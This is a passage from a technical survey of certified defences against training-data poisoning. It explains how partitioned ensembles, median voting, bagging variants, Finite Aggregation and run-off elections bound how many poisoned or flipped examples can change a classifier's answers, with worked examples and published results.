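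With either measure, a person who cares about one particular message still needs the individual certificate for that message, because a guarantee that at least 900 of 1,000 answers will stay the same doesn't show which ones will.

### When one poisoned example cannot change a vote

*Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) uses the term "unit-cost assumption" for the premise that one changed example is enough to take over a fold model. The assumption keeps the calculation simple and allows any kind of model, but it can greatly understate how many changes an ensemble withstands. Suppose that, in the 32–12–6 vote, the runner-up would lose a tie and an attacker needs at least three changes to switch any one model. Eleven models must switch before the runner-up wins, so the attack takes at least 33 changes and the ensemble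 withstands 32 instead of 10.

A developer needs a proven minimum for each model to use such a figure in a proof. Experiments with known attacks can't supply it, because an untested attack might need fewer changes. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) compute the exact minimum number of label flips for very wide neural networks, which behave like a simpler, well-understood kind of model. They then work out which combination of models an attacker could switch with the fewest flips to change the vote. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, ten folds with these minimums certified up to 26.5% more label flips for the median test image than 1,000 folds without them. The result applies only to label flips, and the exact method treats the networks as infinitely wide.

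Hammoudeh and Lowd's method works with any repeatable training procedure but covers only deletions. They train one model on a complete fold, and then another for each example in the fold, leaving out that example. If every model gives the same answer, an attacker must delete at least two examples from the fold to change it. For a fold of 200 messages, this takes 200 extra training runs. Ruling out two deletions would also require a model for every pair of messages, which adds 19,900 runs.

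### Averaging probabilities

Many classifiers return probabilities as well as a class, and an ensemble can average these instead of counting votes. Since a probability lies between 0 and 1, changing one of k models moves the average by at most 1/k, or two percentage points with 50 models. A prediction made by averaging can therefore also have a certificate.

Whether voting or averaging tolerates more compromised models depends on how confident the models are. Suppose that 32 of 50 filters give a message a 60% probability of being spam and the other 18 give it 40%. The average is 52.8%. An attacker who makes three of the 32 output 0% lowers the average to 49.2%, and the message passes as legitimate. With a vote, the attacker would have to flip seven of the 32 to force a tie and eight to win. The average is easier to shift here because an extreme probability affects it more than one near 50%,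 whereas every model's vote counts equally.

Averaging the models' probabilities can also be safer than taking a vote. If 26 filters put the probability at 99% and the other 24 at 49%, the average is 75%, and an attacker has to compromise 13 models to bring it below one half. The vote is only 26–24, so two compromised models are enough to reverse it. Neither method is always safer, but a vote needs only each model's answer. Voting is also easy to apply when there are few possible answers, though long pieces of text seldom match closely enough to be counted as the same answer.

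Some models produce raw scores with no upper or lower limit. Averaging those gives no protection, because one compromised model can return a score so large that it outweighs all the others. Converting each model's scores to probabilities before averaging restores the limit of 1/k on how much one model can change the average.

### Predicting numbers with a median

The same problem arises in regression, where models predict a number instead of a class. Suppose five models estimate the price of a house at $200,000, $300,000, $400,000, $500,000 and $600,000. The mean is $400,000. If an attacker makes the first model predict $100 million, the mean rises above $20 million. Limiting every prediction to a fixed range would help, since one model could then move the mean by at most the width of the range divided by k. However, a sensible range for house prices may have to be very wide.

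The median is the middle value when the predictions are in order. In the example it is also $400,000, but the false prediction of $100 million raises it only to $500,000. Statisticians measure this difference with the breakdown point, the share of values that someone must corrupt to move a result arbitrarily far. For a large set of values, the breakdown point is practically zero for the mean and one half for the median.

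Hammoudeh and Lowd use the median to turn certified regression into certified classification. The user chooses an upper limit on the predicted price, say $540,000. Each model's prediction then counts as a vote on whether the price is within the limit. With an odd number of models, the median is within the limit exactly when a majority of the predictions are. An attacker must therefore reverse that majority to push the median above $540,000, so the existing certificate for votes applies.

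If $k$ is the number of models and $L$ the number whose predictions do not exceed the limit, the median stays within the limit under any

$$R = L - \left\lceil \frac{k}{2} \right\rceil$$

insertions or deletions, where the brackets mean rounding up. In the example with five models, four predictions are at most $540,000, so R = 4 − 3 = 1. The attacker's false prediction of $100 million uses up that one change. A second, replacing the estimate of $300,000, would raise the median to $600,000.

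If 40 of 51 models predict at most $540,000, R is 40 − 26 = 14. Levine and Feizi's formula gives the same result for a 40–11 vote between two classes. Hammoudeh and Lowd prove that the two certificates always agree when there are two classes and an odd number of models.

If the range also has a lower limit, the user repeats the calculation for that limit and takes the smaller of the two results. If 45 of the 51 models predict at least $350,000, the lower limit holds under 45 − 26 = 19 changes and the upper limit under 14. The median therefore stays between the two limits under any 14 insertions or deletions.

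Unlike a certified class, a certified number can still change within the certified range. An attacker with 14 changes might raise the median from $450,000 to $539,000 without breaking the guarantee. A wider range usually gives a larger certificate but lets the attacker do more damage, so the choice depends on how large an error the user can accept. In their tests on house prices, Hammoudeh and Lowd allowed 15% on either side of the true price, so a prediction counted as certified only if it was both accurate and stable. A user valuing a new house doesn't know the true price, and can certify only that the prediction will stay within limits chosen in some other way.

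Using the median instead of the mean seems to sacrifice little accuracy when there is no attack. Hammoudeh and Lowd compared the two in 15 tests of ensembles trained on separate folds to predict house prices, diamond prices, temperatures and life expectancy. They measured how often the prediction fell within the permitted error. The median did better in 11 tests and the mean in three, and they tied in one. Most of the differences were under two percentage points, less than the variation between repeated trials.

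## What more folds cost in accuracy

A certificate can be at most about k/2, so a larger one needs more folds. Each model then trains on fewer examples. With 50 folds, each model in the 1,000-message spam filter would train on only 20 messages. Models trained on too few examples make more mistakes and disagree more often, which shrinks the vote margins that the certificates depend on.

### Why more folds helped with digits and hurt with photographs

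Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on three standard sets of small images when they introduced Deep Partition Aggregation. MNIST has 60,000 handwritten digits for training, CIFAR-10 has 50,000 photographs in ten classes, and GTSRB has 39,209 German traffic signs in 43 classes. The median certificate in the table below is the largest number of training images that could be inserted or deleted with at least half of the test images still guaranteed a correct classification. The last column gives the vote margin this certificate implies, as a share of all votes.

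| Dataset | Folds | Images per fold | Accuracy of one fold model | Accuracy of the ensemble | Median certificate | Implied margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 75% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none | – |
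| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 80% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 | 8% |

These results date from 2021 and come from small networks, so the changes from row to row matter more than the accuracies. On MNIST, going from 1,200 to 3,000 folds multiplied the number of votes by 2.5 and divided the margin by about 2.2, so the certificate rose slightly. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 folds multiplied the votes by five but divided the margin by about nine, so the certificate fell by almost half. More folds raise the certificate only while the margin shrinks more slowly than the number of votes grows. With 1,000 folds, the CIFAR-10 ensemble got fewer than half of the images right, so it had no median certificate.

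The difference comes from how much a model can learn from a few images. Fifty digits were enough for a fold model to recognise 77% of new ones, because most people write a 4 in much the same way. A CIFAR-10 model trained on fifty photographs reached only 23%, where guessing gives 10%. A photographed cat can face any direction, in any light and against any background, and five pictures cover very little of that variety. Even for digits, 3,000 folds was close to the limit. With 20 images in a fold, about one fold in eight contains no example of a given digit, so its model cannot learn that digit.

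The ensemble's accuracy can hide much of the damage from using more folds. With 3,000 folds, each MNIST model was right only half the time, yet the ensemble scored 93.4%, because the right votes all went to one digit while the wrong votes were spread over the other nine. The ensemble's accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points, but its typical margin more than halved.

The median also doesn't show how large the certificates of the easiest photographs can be. No photograph can have a certificate above 25 with 50 folds, but an unusually easy one can reach 125 with 250 folds, even though the typical one has 5. The better choice of k therefore depends on the size of the attack the developer expects.

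### How many folds a large dataset supports

Wang and Feizi made the same comparison on their 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 classes. They also measured how often the right class was among an ensemble's top 100 predictions, which is a much easier test.

| Folds | Accuracy of one fold model | Accuracy of the ensemble | Right class in the best 100 | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
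| 1 | 52.5% | 52.5% | 97.0% | 5.3 hours |
| 3 | 32.9% | 35.9% | 92.7% | 3.7 hours |
| 4 | 24.0% | 32.1% | 92.0% | 3.3 hours |
| 7 | 18.6% | 26.0% | 88.7% | 3.0 hours |
| 9 | 15.4% | 23.6% | 86.9% | 2.9 hours |
| 16 | 10.9% | 18.3% | 83.2% | 2.9 hours |

Training on three folds lowers accuracy by 17 percentage points and can certify robustness to at most one insertion. Training on sixteen lowers it by 34 points and can certify robustness to at most eight. Few developers would give up that much accuracy for protection against so few insertions.

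The fold models were also narrower than the single model, but this explains little of the loss. With four folds, each network was half as wide as the single model. A network of that width still scored 50.7% when trained on all the data, so narrowing accounts for about two of the 20 points lost. Nearly all the rest must come from the smaller training sets.

Voting recovered much less accuracy here than on MNIST. Although poor models can in theory form an accurate ensemble if their mistakes differ enough, the ensembles in these tests did well only where the fold models already did fairly well. Wang and Feizi therefore suggest a simple estimate of the largest workable k, which they call the data-to-complexity ratio. The developer trains single models on smaller and smaller fractions of the data until the accuracy is no longer acceptable. If a tenth of the data is still enough, the dataset supports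 about ten folds. The test is quick, since training on a sixteenth of the photographs took about 12 minutes. The developer has to run it on trusted data to keep the certificates valid, as when choosing any other training setting.

The same dataset can be split into more folds when the task is easier. By the more lenient measure, three folds lower accuracy by only 4 points and sixteen folds lower it by 14.

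Almost all the saving in training time came from the first seven folds. Narrowing the networks further saves little, because the final layer, which computes a score for each of the 1,000 classes, shrinks more slowly than the rest and soon accounts for most of the computation. Very large numbers of folds can even increase the total training time. Levine and Feizi used the same network design for every k, and each model had some fixed overhead. On CIFAR-10, training 50 models took about 75 minutes of computing time on one graphics processor, and training 1,000 took about five hours. A developer with many processors can train the models in parallel.

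### Sharing the images and splitting only the labels

A model doesn't need labels to learn most of what it has to know about photographs, such as how edges form shapes and which shapes tend to occur together. Levine and Feizi's variant for label flips therefore lets the fold models share features but not labels. One network first learns from all the images, without their labels, to turn each image into a list of numbers, its features. For CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi used SimCLR, which trains the network to give two distorted copies of the same picture similar features. Each fold model is then just a simple classifier trained on the features and labels of the images in its fold.

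They chose methods that learn the features once and reuse them. Many other ways of combining labelled and unlabelled data process both together in every training run, so k models would take k passes over the whole dataset.

On CIFAR-10, the shared features almost eliminated the loss of accuracy from splitting the data. With 50 folds, the ensemble's accuracy was 90.9% and its median certificate was 25 flips, the highest that 50 votes allow. With 250 folds, the certificate was 124 out of a possible 125. With 1,000 folds, it was 392 out of 500, and accuracy had fallen only to 89.0%. An ensemble of 1,000 folds without shared features scored 44.5%. The 50 labels in each of those folds are too few to train a network to recognise cats from scratch, but they are often enough to identify a group of images with similar features as cats.

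The gain was smaller on MNIST, because a model can learn digits from few examples anyway. With 3,000 folds, the median certificate rose from 509 to 645 label flips. On the easier task of telling a 1 from a 7, a specialised version certified every image it classified correctly, 95.5% of the total, against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels.

All of this depends on trusting the images, because every classifier uses the same features and one inserted, deleted or altered image could change all 1,000 votes. The theorem also assumes that no image occurs twice in the dataset. A manufacturer that photographs its own products and pays outsiders to label them could reasonably meet these conditions. Someone who collects pictures and captions from the web could not, because whoever writes a false caption can usually choose the picture too. If the features come from another organisation's pretrained network,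 that network must be trusted as well, since a backdoor in it would affect every classifier.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Better features raised the certificates by reducing the number of labelled examples a fold model needs. The Lethal Dose Conjecture of Wang and colleagues relates this number to the amount of poisoning any defence can withstand. For a single input, let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learning method gets that input right with a fixed probability, say 90%. Under the conjecture, a defence with N training examples can tolerate at most about N/n poisoned ones before an attacker can reduce its answer on that input to chance level. The conjecture excludes methods that ignore their training data, such as a filter that labels every message as spam.

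The main argument compares two worlds. Suppose that 1% of messages mention a warranty renewal. These messages are all spam in world A and all legitimate in world B, and the worlds are otherwise identical. A filter can be right in both worlds only if its training data distinguishes them. Such a message appears about once in every 100, so n is about 100. If the training set has 1,000 messages, about ten of them mention a renewal. An attacker in world A who relabels those ten produces a dataset that looks exactly as if it came from world B, and no method can tell the two apart. Here N/n is 1,000/100, which is also ten.

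Wang and colleagues prove both halves of this in general. Let δ be the total variation distance between the worlds, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. In the example δ is 1%. To tell the worlds apart with a confidence advantage of τ, a method needs at least

$$n \ge \frac{\tau}{\delta}$$

clean examples. An attacker can make data from one world look exactly like data from the other by replacing, on average, a share δ of the examples. A small δ therefore makes the task hard to learn and easy to poison.

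This falls short of proving the conjecture, because a task can be hard to learn even if no single alternative world is very close. Wang and colleagues work out three cases:

- In the first, a method can already tell which examples belong together and only has to learn the name of each group. With c equally common groups, n is at least on the order of c, and the attacker has to change about one example in c.
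- In the second, m inputs have nothing in common, so a method can only memorise them one by one. It needs on the order of m examples to come across a given input, and an attacker can corrupt every copy of that input by changing about one example in m.
- In the third, each of c classes forms a round cloud of points (a Gaussian distribution), and the right answer is the class with the nearest centre. If Δ measures how much nearer the right centre is than the next one, n is at least on the order of c/Δ, and the attacker has to change a share of about Δ/c.

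The third result gives only a lower limit for n, which leaves a gap if the true n is much larger. A simple calculation with noisy labels suggests that the gap is real. Suppose that 51% of messages with a certain phrase are spam and 49% are legitimate. A filter needs about 10,000 of them to identify the more common label with 98% confidence. With a million such messages, N/n is 100, but an attacker would have to flip about 10,000 labels to mislead a filter that counts them all. The conjecture seems to suit tasks with consistent labels, but it can greatly underestimate how much poisoning a defence can withstand when learning consists of averaging out noise.

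The conjecture also treats each input separately. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that this overestimates how much an attack can lower general accuracy, because one set of poisoned examples may be unable to affect many inputs at once.

For a developer choosing k, the practical advice is to make each fold just large enough to learn from. Let Δ(s) now stand for the vote margin, as a share of the votes, when each fold has s examples. Since k = N/s, the certificate is about

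$$\rho \approx \frac{k\,\Delta(s)}{2} = \frac{N}{2}\cdot\frac{\Delta(s)}{s},$$

so the best fold size is the one with the largest ratio of margin to size. On CIFAR-10, folds of 1,000 images gave a margin of 36% and a certificate of 25,000 × 0.36/1,000 = 9. Folds of 200 gave 25,000 × 0.04/200 = 5. If n examples are enough for a solid margin, then N/n folds give a certificate on the order of N/n. By the conjecture, no other defence could do better by more than a constant factor. But n differs between inputs. A handwritten 1 is easier to learn than an 8, so any single k is a compromise.

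If this is right, the way to strengthen the defence is to use models that learn from less data, even ones developed without security in mind. Wang and colleagues tested this with data augmentation, which trains a model on randomly altered copies of its images. The augmented models matched the old accuracy with half as many images on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third as many on GTSRB. When the team increased k to match, the ensembles withstood about twice as many changes on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on GTSRB, at similar certified accuracy. The team also trained for three to five times as many passes over the data, with smaller batches and a lower learning rate, so augmentation may not account for all of the improvement.

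An earlier defence based on nearest neighbours, which classifies an image by the labels of the most similar training images, had withstood far more poison than Deep Partition Aggregation when low accuracy was acceptable. The conjecture implies that this defence contained a more data-efficient way of learning. Wang and colleagues built fold models around its measure of similarity and obtained similar certificates from an ordinary vote.

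### Guarantees from learning theory

The certificates so far don't guarantee in advance how many inputs will be safe. In *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021) prove such a guarantee for a method that also splits the data and takes a vote. Their attacker knows the training set and the input to be misclassified, and may add at most t examples. The aim is to keep the attackable rate, the share of inputs on which some such attack succeeds, below a chosen ε.

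To defend against t added examples, the method divides the data at random into 10t + 1 equal blocks and trains a model on each. The added examples can reach at most t blocks. If the majority is wrong about an input, at least 5t + 1 models are wrong, including at least 4t + 1 trained on clean blocks. An attack can therefore succeed only on inputs that about 40% or more of the models would get wrong without it. If a model trained on one clean block is wrong 2% of the time, at most about 5% of inputs are attackable. Defending against 10 added examples takes 101 blocks.

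The number of training examples needed is at most on the order of

$$\frac{dt}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{dt}{\varepsilon} + \frac{d}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{1}{\delta},$$

where δ is now the permitted probability of an unlucky training set, and d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a family of rules is. For linear rules, d is the number of features plus one. Blum and colleagues also construct families of rules for which every possible method needs on the order of dt/ε examples. For those families, splitting and voting is optimal except for the logarithm.

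This agrees with the Lethal Dose Conjecture. Without an attacker, a method needs n ≈ d/ε examples to reach an error of ε. Under the conjecture, tolerating t poisoned examples takes about nt examples in total, so a method trained on N examples can tolerate about N/n poisoned ones.

The guarantee requires that some rule in the family classify every clean example correctly, which real data seldom allow. Blum and colleagues mainly study attackers who add only correctly labelled examples, but the voting result also covers false labels. They show that to resist just one added example, a single support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) may need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of features, even when a wide gap separates the classes. With a vote among 11 blocks, the number needed grows only roughly in proportion to the number of features.

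### When one flip does not change a fold model

Mohgaonkar and colleagues obtained their larger certificates for label flips with EnsembleCert, a method published in April 2026. It counts how many flips it takes to change each fold model's prediction to each of the other classes, instead of assuming that one flip is enough.

When a very wide neural network classifies a test image, its score for each class is in effect a weighted sum over the training labels. Each label's weight depends on how similar its image is to the test image, as measured by the network. With suitable training settings, these weights do not depend on the labels, so flipping a label changes the score by a known amount.

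Suppose there are two classes and five training images, which contribute 4, 3, 3, 1 and −1 to the score for the current answer. The total is 10, and the answer changes if the total falls below zero. Flipping the first label turns 4 into −4 and lowers the total to 2. Then flipping the second lowers it to −4. Flipping the labels with the largest contributions first takes the fewest flips, so changing this answer takes exactly two. With more than two classes, the exact number for a particular class is too hard to compute, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues found upper and lower limits that are nearly equal.

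Suppose five such models vote 5–0 and need 2, 4, 6, 7 and 9 flips to switch. An attacker has to switch three of them, which takes at least 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 flips. The ensemble therefore withstands 11 flips, while an ordinary vote count certifies only two. With many models and classes, finding the combination that needs the fewest flips becomes a version of the knapsack problem (choosing items by weight and value), which a computer can solve here in reasonable time.

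The best number of folds depended on regularisation, a penalty in training that stops a model from fitting its labels too closely. With a strong penalty, the median certificate on CIFAR-10 was 219 flips with ten folds and 173 with 1,000, which is the 26.5% advantage mentioned earlier. On MNIST it was 356 with 12 folds and 82 with 1,200. With a very weak penalty, the CIFAR-10 certificate instead grew almost in proportion to the number of folds.

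A strongly regularised model averages over many labels, so no single label has much influence. Splitting the data leaves each model fewer labels to average, which gives each label more influence, as in the calculation with a million noisy labels. A weakly regularised model may change its answer after one or two flipped labels however much data it has, so its protection has to come from having many models vote.

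Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that a single model trained on all the data could have higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of models of the same kind. On CIFAR-10, one strongly regularised model could still certify some images against 1,000 flipped labels, 2% of the total, whereas an ordinary vote among 1,000 models cannot certify any image against more than 500. A single model trained to tell a 1 from a 7 kept a certified accuracy of almost 80% at an attack size where the best ensemble's had fallen to zero.

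Using many folds can still be useful. The comparison between 219 and 173 holds the type of model fixed, and Levine and Feizi's 392 flips with 1,000 folds is higher than both. Their measure is also stricter, since it requires half of all test images to be classified correctly and certified, while EnsembleCert's median counts only the images that the ensemble classifies correctly.

EnsembleCert also covers much less than an ordinary vote count, since it handles only label flips. The image experiments use features learned from all the unlabelled images, so the images must again be trustworthy. Real networks behave more like infinitely wide ones as they grow wider, but a certificate for an infinitely wide network is not a proof for a real one. For networks of ordinary width, Mohgaonkar and colleagues used a looser method to estimate how many flips each model withstands. It still improved on the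 plain vote count, but it was so slow that they tried it only on CIFAR-10 with a few folds. The method for very wide networks is faster, but certifying one CIFAR-10 image still took about five seconds with 50 folds and almost two minutes with 500, whereas an ordinary certificate only requires counting the votes.

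## Overlapping training sets and other ways to count the votes

Disjoint training has the lowest possible exposure, but each model trains on only one fold and so learns less than it would from more data. Some designs let the training sets overlap, which puts their exposure between that of disjoint training and leave-one-fold-out training. Others keep the folds separate and get more information from the votes.

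### Bagging

The oldest of these designs is bagging, which trains each model on a random sample of the training set and takes a majority vote. The developer puts each example back after drawing it, so a sample can contain some examples twice and others not at all. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011) proposed this as a defence in *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks*. Earlier work had shown that bagging reduces the influence of outliers, and they treated poisoned examples as a kind of outlier. They offered no certificate, but they tested bagging on a widely used spam filter and on a system for detecting attacks on websites, and called the results preliminary but very promising.

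Samples drawn with replacement are usually as large as the training set. With 1,000 draws from 1,000 messages, each sample has a 63% chance of containing any particular message, so one poisoned message reaches about 63% of the models. Counting votes then cannot certify any predictions, as with leave-one-fold-out training. With 20 draws per sample, one poisoned message reaches about 2% of the models, the same share as with 50 disjoint folds.

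Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, turned this into a certificate. They consider an ideal vote among models trained on every possible sample of s draws. Let $p_1$ be the winner's share of that vote and $p_2$ the runner-up's. If an attacker alters r of N training examples, a sample misses all of them with probability $(1 - r/N)^s$. In the worst case, every sample that catches at least one switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up. The answer therefore stays the same if

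$$2\left[1-\left(1-\frac{r}{N}\right)^{s}\right] < p_1 - p_2 .$$

Suppose there are 1,000 training messages, and 90% of the ideal vote is for "spam" and 10% for "legitimate". The certificate then covers 25 alterations for samples of 20 messages, 5 for samples of 100 and none for samples of 1,000. Smaller samples also make the models less accurate, which narrows the gap between $p_1$ and $p_2$. In Jia and colleagues' tests, larger samples gave higher accuracy without an attack, but their certified accuracy fell faster as the attack grew. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, samples of 100 images gave a certified accuracy of 91.1% against 100 altered, inserted or deleted examples. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose considerably when the models used features from a network pretrained on other photographs, which the team assumed to be free of poison.

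For the same split of votes, this certificate is larger than the one for disjoint training. A 45–5 vote among 50 disjoint models withstands at most 20 insertions, while a 90–10 split among models trained on samples of 20 withstands 29. An attacker can put each poisoned message in a different fold, but random samples often include two or three at once, so some of them have no added effect. The difference is larger for alterations, at 25 for random samples and 10 for disjoint folds, because an altered message stays in the same samples but may be hashed to a different fold.

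### Why the bagging certificate can be wrong

The ideal vote would need a model for each of the 10⁶⁰ ways to draw 20 messages from 1,000, which is too many to train. Jia and colleagues instead train 1,000 models on random samples and use their votes to estimate $p_1$ and $p_2$. If 900 of the 1,000 vote "spam", the true share is probably near 90%, but it could be lower, so the calculation uses a cautious lower limit for $p_1$ and a cautious upper limit for $p_2$.

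These limits have to hold for all the test inputs at once. If a developer certifies 10,000 messages and accepts a 0.1% chance that at least one certificate is wrong, the limits for the 900–100 vote are about 84% and 16%, and the certificate falls from 25 alterations to 20. When the two limits overlap, the method gives no answer for that message. Wang and colleagues point out that when a filter keeps receiving new mail, the chance of at least one false certificate grows with every message. Certificates from disjoint training have no such error rate, because the developer counts the votes of all the models there are.

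In published results for CIFAR-10, disjoint training certified more than 46% of the test images against 10 changes and about 34% against 20. Methods based on random samples certified less than 40% against 10 changes and less than 25% against 20. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the estimation. The comparison is fair for insertions and deletions, but an alteration counts as one change in bagging and two in disjoint training. Against 10 alterations, disjoint training therefore certified about 34% and the methods based on random samples less than 40%, so these figures don't show which is better.

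### Hash bagging

A developer could avoid estimation by counting only the votes of the models actually trained. Chen and colleagues calculated what this guarantees when the attacker knows which examples each random sample contains. No answer is safe once the attacker can find a set of examples that, between them, appear in the training samples of more than half of the models.

Random sampling makes it easy to find a few training examples that together reach more than half of the models. Suppose 50 models each train on a random 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. A photograph is in one sample on average, but by chance about 24 photographs should be in six or more. Five of those can reach more than half of the models if they share few samples. In tests by Chen and colleagues with 50 models, certified accuracy against five changes was zero for ordinary bagging and 58.6% when a hash replaced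 the random draw.

Hash bagging limits how many training sets contain any one example. One hash function divides the data into disjoint folds of the chosen size. If the developer wants more models than there are folds, a second hash function divides the same data differently. With 1,000 messages and folds of 20, two hash functions give 100 training sets, and each message is in exactly two of them. Accuracy was about the same as with random samples and varied less between runs.

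The second division brought no benefit in itself. Chen and colleagues varied the number of models and the size of their training sets, and found that the guarantees were strongest when the training sets together used each example exactly once, as in disjoint training. Beyond that point, the defender has more votes, but each poisoned example can also affect more of them. The method is still useful when a developer has other reasons to want more models or larger training sets.

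### Finite Aggregation

Overlap can help if the certificate accounts for which models share data. Wang and colleagues designed Finite Aggregation to use overlap in this way. They cut the data into kd small pieces and train kd models, each on d pieces. Each model trains on 1/k of the data, as with k disjoint folds, but each example is used to train d models instead of one.

In one illustration, six models trained on disjoint parts of the data classify a picture. Three vote "cat", and the others vote "dog", "deer" and "bird". One poisoned example can switch a vote from "cat" to "dog". That ties the two labels at two votes each, so the answer depends on the tie-breaking rule.

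Now let d be 2, which gives 12 pieces and 12 models. Model 1 trains on pieces 1 and 2, model 2 on pieces 2 and 3, and so on, up to model 12, which trains on pieces 12 and 1. Suppose the models answer in the order cat, dog, cat, deer, cat, bird, then repeat that sequence. "Cat" gets six votes, and "dog", "deer" and "bird" get two each, the same proportions as before. Each piece is used to train two neighbouring models, and no two neighbours both vote "cat".

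| Poisoned piece | Votes of its two models | Worst result, cat–dog |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 8 or 9 | cat and dog | 5–3 |
| 4, 5, 10 or 11 | cat and deer | 5–4 |
| 1, 6, 7 or 12 | cat and bird | 5–4 |

"Cat" wins in every case. The attacker can affect two models instead of one, but each vote has half the weight, and one of the two models was not voting "cat" anyway.

To calculate the certificate in general, the developer gives each piece a damage score against each rival class. A model that trains on the piece adds 2 to the score if it votes for the winner, 1 if it votes for a third class and 0 if it already votes for the rival. Let $D_{(1)} \ge D_{(2)} \ge \dots$ be the scores in descending order. The winner c stays ahead of a rival c′ under any r insertions or deletions if

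$$D_{(1)} + \dots + D_{(r)} \;\le\; n_c - n_{c'} - \mathbb{1}[c' < c],$$

and the certificate is the largest r for which this holds against every rival. In the example the highest score is 3 and the margin is 4, so the certificate is 1. A plain count would give every piece the maximum score of 2d, which is 4 here, so it can never yield a larger certificate from the same models. In practice, the team mixes the pieces according to a fixed pseudo-random pattern instead of pairing neighbours.

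The formula also gives an estimate of the possible gain. Let Δ be the vote margin as a share of the votes. If d is very large and the models that share a piece are no more alike than any others, every score is close to the average, (1 + Δ)d, and the certificate is about kΔ/(1 + Δ), compared with kΔ/2 for disjoint training. With 50 folds and a margin of 36%, the typical figure for CIFAR-10, the certificate would rise from 9 to 13. A unanimous vote would gain nothing, because every model an attacker can reach votes for the winner. Measured gains are smaller, since the attacker can choose the most damaging pieces. With d = 32, the finer count gave 38% of the CIFAR-10 test images a larger certificate than a plain count of the same votes, by 1.2 changes on average.

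### When larger training sets are worth the exposure

A developer training 250 models on CIFAR-10 could use 250 disjoint folds of 200 photographs each. With Finite Aggregation, using k = 50 and d = 5, each model could train on 1,000 photographs, but each photograph would then be used to train five models. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the larger training sets raised accuracy without an attack from 55.8% to 70.3%. Certified accuracy against 10 changes rose slightly, from 44.3% to 46.6%, but against 20 changes it fell from 34.0% to 19.6%.

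The larger sets are therefore worth the exposure when the developer expects a small attack. However, most of that advantage comes from their size. Fifty models trained on disjoint sets of 1,000 photographs certified 46.4% against 10 changes, almost as much as the 250 models trained on overlapping sets. The overlap itself helps enough to be worthwhile only with many more models. With d = 32, which takes 1,600 models, the certified share was 50.3%.

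Accuracy without an attack hardly depends on d, so the drawback of overlap is the extra computation. According to *Run-Off Election*, training 250 models on disjoint parts of the data took about 3 hours on one graphics processor, while Finite Aggregation with d = 16 took 47.3 hours. Classifying each new image also requires running 4,000 networks instead of 250.

### What a collective certificate adds

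The collective certificate of Chen and colleagues also gives a stronger guarantee for the same models. It limits the total number of answers that one poisoned dataset can change. They calculate this limit with an integer program that treats each model as either poisoned or not. The program searches for the set of poisoned models that would overturn the most answers, given the number of changes the attacker can make.

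For 20 simple classifiers trained on records of a bank's telephone sales calls, the individual certificates could not rule out that one change would overturn 401 of 10,000 predictions. The collective calculation reduced this number to 282. For five changes, it reduced the number only from 5,314 to 5,070. An attacker who can make more changes has far more combinations of models to choose from, and one of those combinations is likely to overturn most of the close votes at once.

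On CIFAR-10 with 50 disjoint folds, the individual certificates guaranteed 4,705 correct answers out of 10,000 against 10 changes, while the collective calculation guaranteed 5,113. That gain of four percentage points is about the same as the gain from 1,600 overlapping models and takes no extra training, but the collective guarantee doesn't show which answers are safe.

The best figure came from dividing the test images into batches and adding up the results, although in theory a single calculation for all 10,000 images is more precise. The solver had a time limit of two seconds per image. It couldn't finish the single large problem in time, and the bound it had reached by then guaranteed only 4,848 correct answers.

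### A run-off between the top two classes

In the 3–1–1–1 vote about the cat, the votes for "deer" and "bird" didn't count towards either "cat" or "dog". Most classifiers give every class a score, however, so the developer can look up which of the two each model rated higher. *Run-Off Election* uses these scores in a second round of voting. The first round selects the two classes with the most votes, and in the second every model votes for whichever of them it scored higher.

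Suppose seven models trained on disjoint folds vote as follows, and "cat" wins any tie.

| Model | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | cat | cat |
| 4 and 5 | dog | dog |
| 6 | deer | cat |
| 7 | bird | cat |

In an ordinary vote, "cat" beats "dog" 3–2. One poisoned example can switch model 3's vote and make "dog" win 3–2, so the certificate is zero. In the run-off, "cat" wins 5–2, and it still wins 4–3 if one vote switches.

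To certify the result, the developer also has to rule out two other attacks. The attacker could try to knock "cat" out in the first round, but two classes would have to overtake it, and one switched vote cannot do this. For example, moving a vote from "cat" to "deer" produces a three-way tie at two votes each, and "cat" goes through because it wins ties. The attacker could also change the opponent "cat" faces in the second round, for example by moving a vote from "dog" to "deer" so that "deer" goes through instead. If "cat" also leads "deer" and "bird" by at least 5–2 in a direct choice, it survives this attack too, and the run-off raises the certificate from zero to one.

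For larger ensembles, the hard part is finding the fewest votes an attacker must switch for two classes to overtake the winner together. If the winner's leads over them are a and b, counting an extra vote where the winner would win a tie, the number m follows from smaller cases:

$$m(a,b) = 1 + \min\{\,m(a-2,\,b-1),\; m(a-1,\,b-2)\,\} \quad\text{for } a, b \ge 2 .$$

Each switched vote goes from the winner to one rival, so the winner's lead over that rival falls by 2 and its lead over the other falls by 1. Once either lead is 1 or less, the number of votes the attacker still needs to switch is half the larger lead, rounded up.

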